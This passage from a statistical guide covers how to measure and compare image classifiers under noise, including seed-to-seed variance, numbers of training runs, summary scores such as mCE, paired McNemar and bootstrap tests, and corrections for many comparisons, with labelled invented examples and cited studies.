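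A common mistake is to treat ten draws on 200 images as 2,000 independent tests, which would give a standard deviation of 0.9 points for new images instead of the correct 2.4.

### How much clean accuracy varies between training runs

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst and best runs scored 89.01% and 90.83%. With 500 seeds and longer training, the standard deviation was 0.20 points. On ImageNet, accuracy across 50 runs of a ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range of about 0.4 points. These figures probably understate the variation, because all 50 runs started from the same pretrained network and only the final layer had new random weights.

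Picard warns that a gap of this size between the best and worst seed is often enough to get a new method published. Researchers who keep adjusting and rerunning a method may also pick a lucky seed without noticing. Picard therefore recommends reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that most of this variation is harmless. He trained a similar nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. He then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images each. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so a lucky seed gave almost no advantage on new images.

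His explanation applies the coin-toss formula used for noise to the randomness of training. Let ε be the share of training runs that get an image wrong. If runs make their errors on different images independently, the variance in test accuracy is the mean of ε(1−ε) over the test images, divided by the number of images. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance leaves the real differences between the networks, which have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

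Picard interprets the same kind of spread as a sign that some seeds are inherently better. Jordan's evidence is stronger, because he tested whether good seeds stay good. Jordan's result may also explain most of Picard's spread. If the mean of ε(1−ε) grows in proportion to the error rate, the limited test set alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.19 points in Picard's longer training runs, and he measured 0.20.

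The argument holds only if training runs long enough and the test images resemble the training images. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the real differences had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so a tester who shortens training to run more seeds can overestimate the spread. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images, but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. He doesn't know why the differences are larger there.

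A classifier trained on clean photographs has had no training on noisy images, so a small spread in clean accuracy across seeds doesn't guarantee a small spread under noise.

### How much accuracy on damaged images varies

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random initialisation. They also did 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested every network on clean images and on severity level 5 of ImageNet-C. The table shows the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

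| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Increased brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

For ResNet-50, the spread under pixelation is 2.4 points, 24 times the spread on clean images. Nearly all of it comes from real differences in how well the networks handle pixelated images. At an accuracy of 19.7%, the limit of 50,000 test images could cause a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803/50,000), or 0.18 points.

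Clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted images. For every corruption, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two included zero, so a tester can't find the most robust of several runs by picking the one with the best clean accuracy.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to overlook this kind of variation. It proposes a training method that keeps the parts of a network whose outputs change least under corruption and adds altered copies of them. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 this way with eight seeds and compared it with one run of ordinary training. The table lists the eight runs in order of accuracy on ImageNet-C. ImageNetV2-C applies the same corruptions to a newer set of photographs.

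| Run | ImageNet-C | ImageNetV2-C | Clean ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.9% | 24.4% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 34.2% | 25.8% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 26.3% | 68.2% |
| 6 | 35.0% | 26.4% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 26.5% | 68.4% |
| 4 | 35.3% | 26.6% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 26.6% | 68.3% |
| 7 | 35.8% | 27.0% | 68.2% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% |
| Standard deviation, runs 1–8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

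The paper calls the variance in both clean and corrupted accuracy "minimal". That is true of clean accuracy, but the standard deviation on ImageNet-C is seven times as large. Much of this is due to run 8, without which the standard deviation falls to 0.50 points. There is no reason to exclude run 8, though, because it was also more than two points above the average of the other runs on ImageNetV2-C. It therefore seems to have produced a more robust network rather than one that happened to do well on the ImageNet-C photographs.

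Yang and colleagues also conclude that a lucky seed doesn't explain the improvement. This conclusion is better supported, since all eight runs beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C, by 2.5 points on average, and the method also helped many other networks. However, they ran ordinary training only once. If it varies as much as the new method, the standard error of the 2.5-point difference is about 1.06 points, and the result is only just significant at the 5% level. Run 8 causes most of that uncertainty by raising the estimated spread.

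The variation matters more for the paper's smaller comparisons. To choose how to alter the copies, Yang and colleagues tried six operations and listed one ImageNet-C score for each. Five of the scores lie between 35.3% and 35.6%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point between runs, another set of seeds could easily reorder those five.

The largest differences between seeds appear in a worst-case test. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy. They then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 images per network, that changing each pixel value by at most 0.007 could not alter the predicted class. The share of images with such a proof, called certified robustness, averaged 54.3%, with a gap of 83 points between the highest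 and lowest networks. Its standard deviation was 28.9 points, whereas that of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points.

The small number of images could account for a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so most of this variation must come from the networks. But certified robustness differs from accuracy under random noise because it depends on the most damaging change within the limit. The program also stopped checking an image after five minutes, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a damaging change exists.

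The variation between runs also depends on the size of the permitted change. At 0.007, about half of the images had a proof, so a small difference in a network's tolerance could move many images across the limit. The standard deviation was lower at 0.006 and 0.008, where an average of 81.6% and 22.3% of images had a proof.

The same effect can occur in a noise sweep. In the invented pilot run used earlier to choose noise levels, accuracy fell from 55.0% at σ = 0.16 to 37.2% at σ = 0.23. If another training seed gave a network that tolerated 5% more noise, its accuracy in that range would be about 2.4 points higher. Between σ = 0.02 and 0.04, where the curve is nearly flat, the same difference would change accuracy by only 0.1 points. A report should therefore give the spread between seeds at each intensity.

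None of these studies reports the spread between training runs for Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise alone. The table from D'Amour and colleagues has no noise column, and Yang and colleagues give only averages over all the corruptions. A standard deviation of 1 point is a reasonable assumption for planning a sweep, but the tester should replace it with a measured value as soon as possible, because the measurements above range from 0.2 to 2.4 points.

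Each method also needs its own measurement of how much accuracy varies between runs. Jordan lowered his network's accuracy to about 87.5% in two ways, by removing 80% of the training data and by removing data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The runs without augmentation had 3.5 times the variance of the runs with less data, even though average accuracy was the same.

Some classifiers keep adjusting to the test images, which adds another source of variation. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) repeated this adaptation five times on ImageNet-C, starting from the same trained network each time. Most standard deviations were below 1 point. For one method that adds random noise to its updates to protect privacy, the standard deviation was 2.18 points at an average accuracy of 61.4%. Making the updates a tenth as large reduced it to 0.84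 points but lowered accuracy to 56.1%. Testers also have to repeat the adaptation for such classifiers, even when the claim is about a single trained model.

### How many training runs

The usual 95% interval for a method's average accuracy is the mean of the runs plus or minus t·s/√S, where S is the number of training runs, s is the standard deviation of their accuracies, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is large when there are few runs, because s is then uncertain. This table assumes that s is exactly 1 point.

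| Training runs | Multiplier t | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ± 9.0 points | 0.4 to 32 points |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval. Halving it again takes about eight more runs, so five is a sensible minimum for a claim about a method, and ten is better if the expected difference is around 1 point. Both intervals assume the runs roughly follow a bell curve. An outlier like run 8 shows that this assumption can fail, so it is worth publishing every run's result along with the mean.

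*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) gives an example with three runs. It compares three variants of an image-recognition system on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The averages were within 0.14 points of one another and the standard deviations between runs were 0.12 to 0.38 points, but the 95% intervals for the differences extended 0.7 to 1.8 points to either side. As the paper correctly says, these results don't establish that the variants perform equally well.

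Publishing the seed makes a single run reproducible, but one run doesn't show how much the result would change with a different seed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) calls it risky to fix one seed for the sake of "replicability". He found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 recent papers on language processing.

### Choosing the best run

Bethard also argues that developers should tune the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate. Jordan's experiment suggests that this barely improves clean accuracy when the network has trained for long enough. It might improve accuracy under noise, because some runs really are more robust.

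Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves to test whether seeds that do well on one half also do well on the other. The correlation between a network's certified robustness on the two halves was above 0.96 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 for networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. They conclude that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on other images. However, the low correlation could be partly due to the small number of images. Having only 50 images in each half can cause a standard deviation of up to 7 points, and the Mars networks differed by only 5 to 12 points.

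A developer who needs one good model can train several and keep the most robust, as long as they choose it using noisy validation images and measure the published accuracy on separate test images. A claim about the method has to be based on every run. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 1 point, reporting only the best adds almost a point to the method's score.

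*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* trains each model with three seeds and deploys the one that scores best on the clean test images. This probably inflates the clean accuracy slightly. It should affect accuracy under noise less, if clean accuracy predicts robustness as poorly for these models as it did for those D'Amour and colleagues tested.

### Dividing a fixed budget

For a training method, the variance of the average accuracy is approximately

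s²/S + v/N + m/(N·R·S).

S is the number of training runs, N the number of images and R the number of noise draws per image in each run. The true standard deviation between runs is s, the variance of q between images is v, and the mean of q(1−q) is m. The formula assumes that the same images are difficult for every run and that each run gets new noise draws.

The next table uses s = 1 point, with v = 0.11 and m = 0.05 from the earlier example. Every row takes 100,000 predictions at one noise intensity.

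| Training runs | Images | Draws per image | Standard error of the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.06 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.10 |

The extra noise draws in the first row barely reduce the error, because most of it comes from having only one training run. In the last row, the small number of images cancels the benefit of ten training runs. The best plan is to use every available image, with one noise draw per image, and as many training runs as possible.

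The rows take the same number of predictions but very different amounts of training. Jordan's full CIFAR-10 training passes 50,000 images through the network 64 times, or 3.2 million images. A training step takes about three times as much computing as a prediction, so one run takes as much computing as 9.6 million predictions. A sweep with eight noise levels and 10,000 images takes 80,000 predictions. One more training run therefore takes as much computing as 120 such sweeps, so using fewer images or noise draws will almost never save enough computing for another run.

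A tester without the budget to retrain can still compare the existing networks, but the conclusion should apply only to those networks, not to the methods that produced them. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute than full retraining, but it leaves out the variation from pretraining, so the measured variation is a lower limit on the total.

For a claim about one trained model, the tester can use every available image once before repeating any with a new noise draw. With 10,000 predictions per intensity, one draw on each of 10,000 images gives a standard error of 0.40 points in the example, while ten draws on each of 1,000 images give 1.07. More draws are useful when the tester has only a few hundred images and wants an exact result for those images, or needs to know how often noise changes the predicted class of each image.

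### Seeding in practice

If every model gets the same noisy images, much of the random variation from the noise cancels out when the tester subtracts one model's accuracy from another's. Paired tests rely on this cancellation. The simplest way to keep the images the same is to generate them once and save them in a lossless format. If they take up too much space, the program can recreate them from the noise seed each time.

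Different images need independent noise. People often break this by resetting the random generator to the same seed inside the function that adds the noise. Every image of the same size then gets the same noise pattern, so errors on different images are no longer independent, and the formulas above can give an uncertainty that is far too small. Noise patterns can also repeat when parallel worker processes load the images and each starts with a copy of the same generator.

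If one generator is used for the whole test set, the noise on an image depends on how many images came before it, so changing the image order or the number of workers changes the noise. It is safer to give each image its own generator, with a seed computed from the noise seed, the image's number, the noise type and the draw number. Each image then gets the same noise in any order and on any machine with the same software.

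The tester can include the noise intensity when calculating the seed or leave it out. If it is left out, the program uses the same random numbers at every intensity, so the noise on an image gets stronger without changing its pattern. For salt-and-pepper noise, the pixels replaced at p = 0.03 are also replaced at p = 0.06. This makes the accuracy curve smoother, but a lucky draw affects the results at every intensity.

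Seeds computed from file names can change between runs. Python's built-in hash function turns text into a number, but by default that number is different each time the program starts. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* used hash-based seeds for the random masks in its corruptions, so it had to fix PYTHONHASHSEED before starting the program. Otherwise the masks would have differed between runs, even with every other random generator correctly seeded. Using a checksum such as SHA-256, or the image number, avoids the problem.

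The same study shows how to match the number of runs to the claim. It ran the frozen models once with a fixed seed, but used three seeds for everything that involved fitting a new component. It also seeded Python, NumPy and PyTorch separately and switched on PyTorch's deterministic mode, because graphics processors can otherwise add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the results.

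Such rounding differences rarely matter in a finished model, but during training they can grow until the result is a different network. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much variation as a new seed, although this depended on the length of training. Running the same training seed twice without deterministic settings may therefore give two different networks. Fixing the initial weights and varying only the data order doesn't necessarily reduce the spread either.

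A few quick tests catch most seeding errors:

- Running the sweep twice with the same noise seed, after restarting the program, should give identical noisy images. Comparing a checksum of the image data is enough.
- Changing the batch size, the image order or the number of workers should leave the noisy images unchanged.
- Adding Gaussian noise to two flat grey images with different image numbers should give unrelated patterns. For 224-by-224 colour images, the correlation should be within about 0.01 of zero.
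- Changing the noise seed should change accuracy by roughly the amount that the formula predicts. A much larger change suggests that images share their noise, and no change at all suggests that the program ignores the seed.

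## Comparing models across a sweep

The ranking of two classifiers can reverse as noise gets stronger, and which one looks more robust then depends on the summary score. The numbers in this table are invented. Models A and B and an older baseline classify the same 2,000 images into ten classes, with one draw of Gaussian noise per image at each intensity.

| σ | Model A | Model B | Baseline | A minus B |
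|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 96% | 86% | 75% | +10 points |
| 0.04 | 94% | 85% | 70% | +9 |
| 0.08 | 88% | 81% | 58% | +7 |
| 0.16 | 64% | 66% | 32% | −2 |
| 0.32 | 22% | 34% | 14% | −12 |

If accuracy changes smoothly between the levels, the two curves cross at about σ = 0.14. A is the better choice for a camera with noise below that level, and B for one with noise above it.

### The curve and its uncertainty band

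The tester should plot accuracy against noise intensity before computing any score. For one trained model with 64% accuracy on 2,000 images, the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36/2,000), or 1.07 percentage points, so a 95% band extends about 2.1 points either way. For a claim about a training method, the band has to come from several training runs, because accuracy under noise can differ by a point or more between runs.

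The caption should state what a figure's shaded band shows. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), shades one standard deviation across ten runs, which describes how much individual networks vary. A band showing the standard error of their mean would be less than a third as wide.

Two models can perform differently even when their bands overlap. At σ = 0.16, A's band runs from 61.9% to 66.1% and B's from 63.9% to 68.1%, but a paired test on the same images can still detect a difference. A second plot, of A minus B with its own band, shows the difference directly.

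### Turning a curve into one number

These are the usual summary scores:

- **Mean accuracy** is the average over the noisy levels, without the clean images.
- **Area under the curve** joins neighbouring points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range. The result depends on the horizontal axis. On a plain σ axis, the gap from 0.16 to 0.32 fills half the range. On a logarithmic axis, which has to leave out the clean point, every doubling of σ counts equally.
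- **Half-accuracy intensity** is the σ at which accuracy falls to half its clean value.
- **Corruption error (CE)** is the model's total error over the levels divided by the baseline model's total error, as a percentage.
- **Relative corruption error** does the same with the rise in error above each model's own clean error.
- **Retention** is mean noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Score | A | B | Winner | Question it answers |
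|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 67.0% | 66.5% | A | Which is right more often if all tested levels are equally common? |
| Area, plain σ axis | 63.8% | 64.4% | B | Which is right more often if every σ up to 0.32 is equally common? |
| Area, logarithmic axis | 70.0% | 68.8% | A | Which is right more often if every doubling of σ is equally common? |
| Half-accuracy σ | 0.21 | 0.26 | B | Which tolerates more noise before losing half its accuracy? |
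| CE (lower is better) | 58.4% | 59.3% | A | Which makes fewer errors, as a share of the baseline's? |
| Relative CE (lower is better) | 92.1% | 61.9% | B | Which loses fewer points to noise, compared with the baseline? |
| Retention | 0.70 | 0.77 | B | Which keeps a larger share of its own clean accuracy? |

For a single noise type, CE ranks models in the same order as mean accuracy, because it divides every model's error by the same number. The two rankings can differ only when the tester averages CE over several noise types.

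A model can score well on relative CE and retention because its accuracy on clean images is low. B scores much better than A on both, but A is more accurate at every level up to σ = 0.08. A program that labels every picture "cat" would have a perfect relative CE of 0 and a retention of 1. These scores are useful for studying how noise affects a network, but accuracy at the noise levels expected in use is more useful to a buyer. For example, if 70% of a camera's pictures have σ = 0.04, 20% have 0.08 and 10% have 0.16, the expected accuracy is 89.8% for A and 82.3% for B.

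With few classes, a classifier may not have a half-accuracy intensity. If there are two equally common classes, for example, accuracy hardly falls below 50%, so a good classifier never loses half its accuracy. The midpoint between clean accuracy and chance is then a better threshold. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, use a related score. For each image, they scale up one random noise pattern until the network makes an error, then take the median noise size over the test set. With Gaussian noise, the median was 39.0 for an ordinary ResNet-50, or a typical change of about 0.10 per value on a 224-by-224 image.

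Real comparisons produce the same disagreements. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven medical datasets and tested them under Gaussian noise and four other corruptions. ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance and ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under corruption, 1.57 against 3.14 for ABMIL, which started from a lower clean score on most datasets. The researchers used five training seeds, ran no formal tests, and warn that the differences between the best models are often small.

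Models can rank differently on different measures, and a score that combines the measures can depend on which models are compared. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-13B had the highest average accuracy under 14 corruptions (72.5%). The older ViLT averaged 65.7% but lost the smallest share of its clean accuracy (7.8%, against 9.2% for LLaVA-13B). The benchmark's combined score ranks ViLT as the most robust. It rescales five measures, including the rise in error at the first severity level and the slope across levels, so that the lowest value of each among the compared models becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them up. Adding one very poor model can therefore change the order of the others.

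### What newer networks gained

Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the baseline and average CE over their 15 corruption types to get the mean corruption error (mCE), the standard score on ImageNet-C. They average relative CE separately.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
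| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter but relative mCE rose slightly. The 2019 paper concludes that better accuracy explains most of the gain and that robustness itself had barely changed. However, the last three rows show that DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine more features from different parts of the network, improved on both scores.

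The results for Gaussian noise also show a weakness of the relative score. AlexNet's average error was 88.6%, and ResNet-50's CE of 80 implies an error of about 70.9%. Noise raised AlexNet's error by 45.1 points and ResNet-50's by about 47.0, which gives the published relative CE of 104. But AlexNet's accuracy on clean images was only 56.5%, and it lost 80% of that. ResNet-50 lost 62% of its accuracy, so it was clearly more robust by retention, and it still classified 29% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 11% for AlexNet.

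Averaging over corruption types also gives noise less influence on mCE. AlexNet's error was 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so one extra point of error adds 1.1 points to the CE for impulse noise but 1.8 to the CE for brightness.

Published mCE figures are comparable only if they use the same formula and baseline. In one of their comparisons, Yang and colleagues use "mCE" to mean a plain average error over four benchmarks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) divides by the errors of the model with the lowest clean accuracy in its comparison, so a score of 100 corresponds to that model rather than to AlexNet.

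For new designs, it still matters whether noisy accuracy improves more than clean accuracy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* that their network improved clean ImageNet accuracy by 3.18% and corruption robustness by 2.66% over a comparable network. If both figures are percentage points of accuracy, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy grew by about half a point.

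### Recent models under noise

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can get some questions right without seeing the picture, so chance is the wrong floor for their accuracy. Saxena and colleagues measured the floor by removing the images. Nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters lost an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, whose questions depend mainly on what the picture shows, and 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions. They call this loss the visual gain. They then divide the drop caused by a corruption by the visual gain and call the result "Relative Corruption Error", which is different from the 2019 score of that name.

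This table gives MMBench results under the strongest shot noise, averaged over the models in each family. The last column is the family's average drop divided by its average visual gain.

| Model family | Clean accuracy | Under shot noise | Drop | Share of visual gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (3 models) | 89.8% | 84.6% | 5.1 points | 11% |
| Molmo2 (2) | 88.5% | 82.8% | 5.6 | 12% |
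| InternVL3.5 (3) | 87.3% | 74.9% | 12.4 | 27% |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 85.3% | 72.4% | 12.9 | 29% |

One model family can lose more than twice as much accuracy as another with similar clean accuracy. On MMBench, shot noise was the only noise type among any model's five most harmful corruptions. It may not be the most harmful type at equal strength, because the benchmark didn't match the types by squared error. At its lowest level, Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which Saxena and colleagues sensibly don't treat as a real improvement.

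Dividing by visual gain can also mislead when the gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean images and only 7.1 points less without images. Its average score over all corruptions was −6.8%, the best in the comparison, although its mCE of 98.9 was among the worst. The negative score means that the model answered slightly more questions correctly with corrupted images than with clean ones, but the difference was only about half a point of accuracy, or roughly three of the 532 questions.

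The paper argues that cases where accuracy rises with severity reflect "true model behavior rather than sampling variance", because the benchmark used one fixed noise draw per image. But another draw or another set of questions could give a different order. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, where its unmodified model scored 59.3%, 60.9% and 58.3% at three rising levels of Gaussian noise. When accuracy changes this little, the tester should check that every level uses the same questions before interpreting the order.

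Training can still improve accuracy under noise. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), a version of LLaVA scored 59.5% on GQA under severity level 3 noise, and 61.5% when trained with a method that includes denoising the model's internal image features. This 2-point gain is similar to the gains under blur, weather and digital corruptions, which were between 1.9 and 2.6 points. The similarity suggests that the training improved how the model uses images in general, rather than its tolerance of noise in particular.

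*DINOv3* (2025) reports that its largest network, trained on unlabelled images, had the best ImageNet-C result among the image-only models it compared. That lead doesn't extend to every DINOv3 model. In *Technical note on* (2026), a small DINOv3 network reached only 39.4% on CIFAR-10-C with level 3 Gaussian noise, using the best of eight classification methods. With the best method for each, a ResNet-50 reached 41.6% and a version of CLIP reached 50.8%. CIFAR-10-C images are only 32 pixels wide, so this test is very different from ImageNet-C.

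*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, but that noise is among those that affect them more. The evidence here comes mostly from small and medium-sized open models, and the strongest closed models of late 2026 may do better.

### A paired test for two fixed models

A paired test needs the same noisy images for every model, as in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026). This is harder when models resize images differently. Adding the noise after each model's resizing gives every model the same σ at its input. Adding it to the original file is closer to practical use, but shrinking the image then weakens the noise. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) takes the second approach in its test of the large model GLM-5.3. A report should state whether the noise was added before or after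 resizing.

For two fixed models at one intensity, McNemar's test compares the images on which exactly one of them is right. At σ = 0.16 in the invented example, the 2,000 images might divide like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 1,120 | 160 |
| **A wrong** | 200 | 520 |

The test has three steps:

1. Ignore the 1,640 images on which both models are right or both are wrong, because they don't affect the difference in accuracy.
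2. Assume that the models are equally accurate. Each of the other 360 images is then as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss.
3. Calculate how often 360 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 200 to 160, in either direction. The answer, about 0.04, is the p-value.

When there are more than about 25 such images, a quick approximation is (200 − 160)²/360 = 4.4. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

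The p-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so the report should also include a confidence interval. If b and c are the two counts of disagreement and N is the number of images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N)/N. Here it is 0.95 points, so B leads by 2.0 points with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.9. Testing each model on a separate set of 2,000 images would give a standard error of 1.51 points, and the same difference would not be significant. Each separate set would need to be about two and a half times as large to match the precision of the paired test.

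McNemar's test allows only one result per image and model. If each image has several noise draws, the tester can instead average each model's results over the draws and subtract B's average from A's for every image. The standard deviation of these differences divided by √N is the standard error of the mean difference.

### A bootstrap for the whole sweep

Scores such as the half-accuracy intensity have no simple formula for their standard error. A bootstrap works for all of them. It imitates the choice of a new test set by drawing images from the existing one:

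1. Save a table with one row per image and one column for each combination of model and intensity. Each entry is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, or the average if there are several draws.
2. Draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some images appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recompute both accuracy curves, all the summary scores and the differences between the models.
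4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. For each difference, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

Each row has to stay together because an image that is hard at σ = 0.08 is usually hard at 0.16 too, and the same images are often hard for both models. Drawing images separately for each noise level or model would lose these correlations and give the wrong interval.

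In the example, A's mean accuracy is 0.5 points higher than B's. If the difference per image has a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible, the standard error is 30/√2,000 = 0.67 points and the interval runs from −0.8 to +1.8. The data therefore can't show which model has the higher mean accuracy, even though the models' accuracies differ clearly at both ends of the curve. Printing the higher mean in bold in a table would hide both the uncertainty and those differences.

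### Comparing training methods

A claim about the methods that produced A and B needs several networks per method. The tester can then resample the runs as well as the images:

1. Test every network on the same noisy images.
2. Draw runs with replacement from method A's networks, as many as there are, and do the same separately for method B.
3. Draw one set of images with replacement and use it for all the selected networks.
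4. Average the results for each method, recompute the score and subtract.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the same percentiles as before.

This bootstrap works badly with very few runs. With five runs, it underestimates the part of the standard error due to training by about 11%, and its percentiles don't allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. An interval from Student's t distribution is a useful check. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 1 point in each, this interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the difference, not including uncertainty from the choice of images.

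A permutation test, another check, calculates how often randomly dividing the networks into two groups gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are 252 ways to divide ten networks into two labelled groups of five. If all five from method A beat all five from method B, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per method there are only 20 ways, so the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the difference.

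Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, report bootstrapped standard errors from five seeds. Their method adds noise to all the training images in some passes through the data and to none in the others. For a ResNet-50 that already used AugMix, adding impulse noise this way lowered the reported mCE from 83.2 ± 0.2 to 82.0 ± 0.1. This drop is more than five times the standard error of the difference, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. Clean error fell from 23.8 ± 0.2% to 23.3 ± 0.2%, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference and could be chance.

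### Many noise types and levels

A sweep with three noise types at four levels each allows 12 tests of the same two models. If the models were equally accurate in every condition and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 in 46% of such sweeps. Tests on the same images are not independent, which usually lowers that figure, but it stays well above 5%.

The simplest protection is to name one main score and one test before seeing the results, such as the difference in mean accuracy over all 12 conditions. The separate levels then describe where the difference arises. If the claim is about particular levels, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent:

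1. Sort the 12 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on up to 0.05/1.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only those before it count as significant.

Suppose nine of the twelve p-values are below 0.001 and the others are 0.012, 0.04 and 0.30. The tenth smallest, 0.012, is significant because it is below its limit of 0.05/3 = 0.017. The eleventh, the 0.04 from the McNemar example, is no longer significant because its limit is 0.05/2 = 0.025. The better-known Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/12 = 0.004, so 0.012 would not be significant either.

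The bootstrap can also give a band that covers the whole difference curve. In each repetition, the tester divides every level's deviation from the observed difference by that level's standard error and keeps the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 as the band's multiplier. For 12 independent conditions, the multiplier would be about 2.86. Correlated levels make it smaller, so this band is often narrower than a Bonferroni band.

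Choosing the most interesting condition after a first look is acceptable if new data confirm the result. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* calls its first tests of several corruption levels on GLM-5.3 exploratory. It then tested two severe levels on 1,550 MMMU-Pro questions that had not been used to choose them, and limited its confirmed conclusions to those levels and those questions.

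Choosing between variants of a method counts as a comparison too. Wiemann and colleagues tried both Gaussian and impulse noise with every training method and concluded that the right noise type for an architecture always helps. If two variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.2 points, the higher score overstates that variant's performance by about 0.1 points on average. This bias is small compared with their gains of one to three points under corruption, but several of their gains on clean images are only 0.1 points.

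### When a model has trained on noise

A noise sweep measures something different if the model was trained on the test noise. Under the original ImageNet-C protocol, researchers should avoid training on the benchmark's corruptions and say clearly if they did. They can tune their methods on the benchmark's extra corruptions, such as speckle, instead.

Before 2020, several studies had found that training on noise helped little against other kinds of damage. Rusak and colleagues showed that this depends on how strong the noise is and how it is used in training. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images had Gaussian noise and half were clean. Of the nine values of σ they tried, about 0.5 worked best. This table gives their results with and without the three noise types in ImageNet-C.

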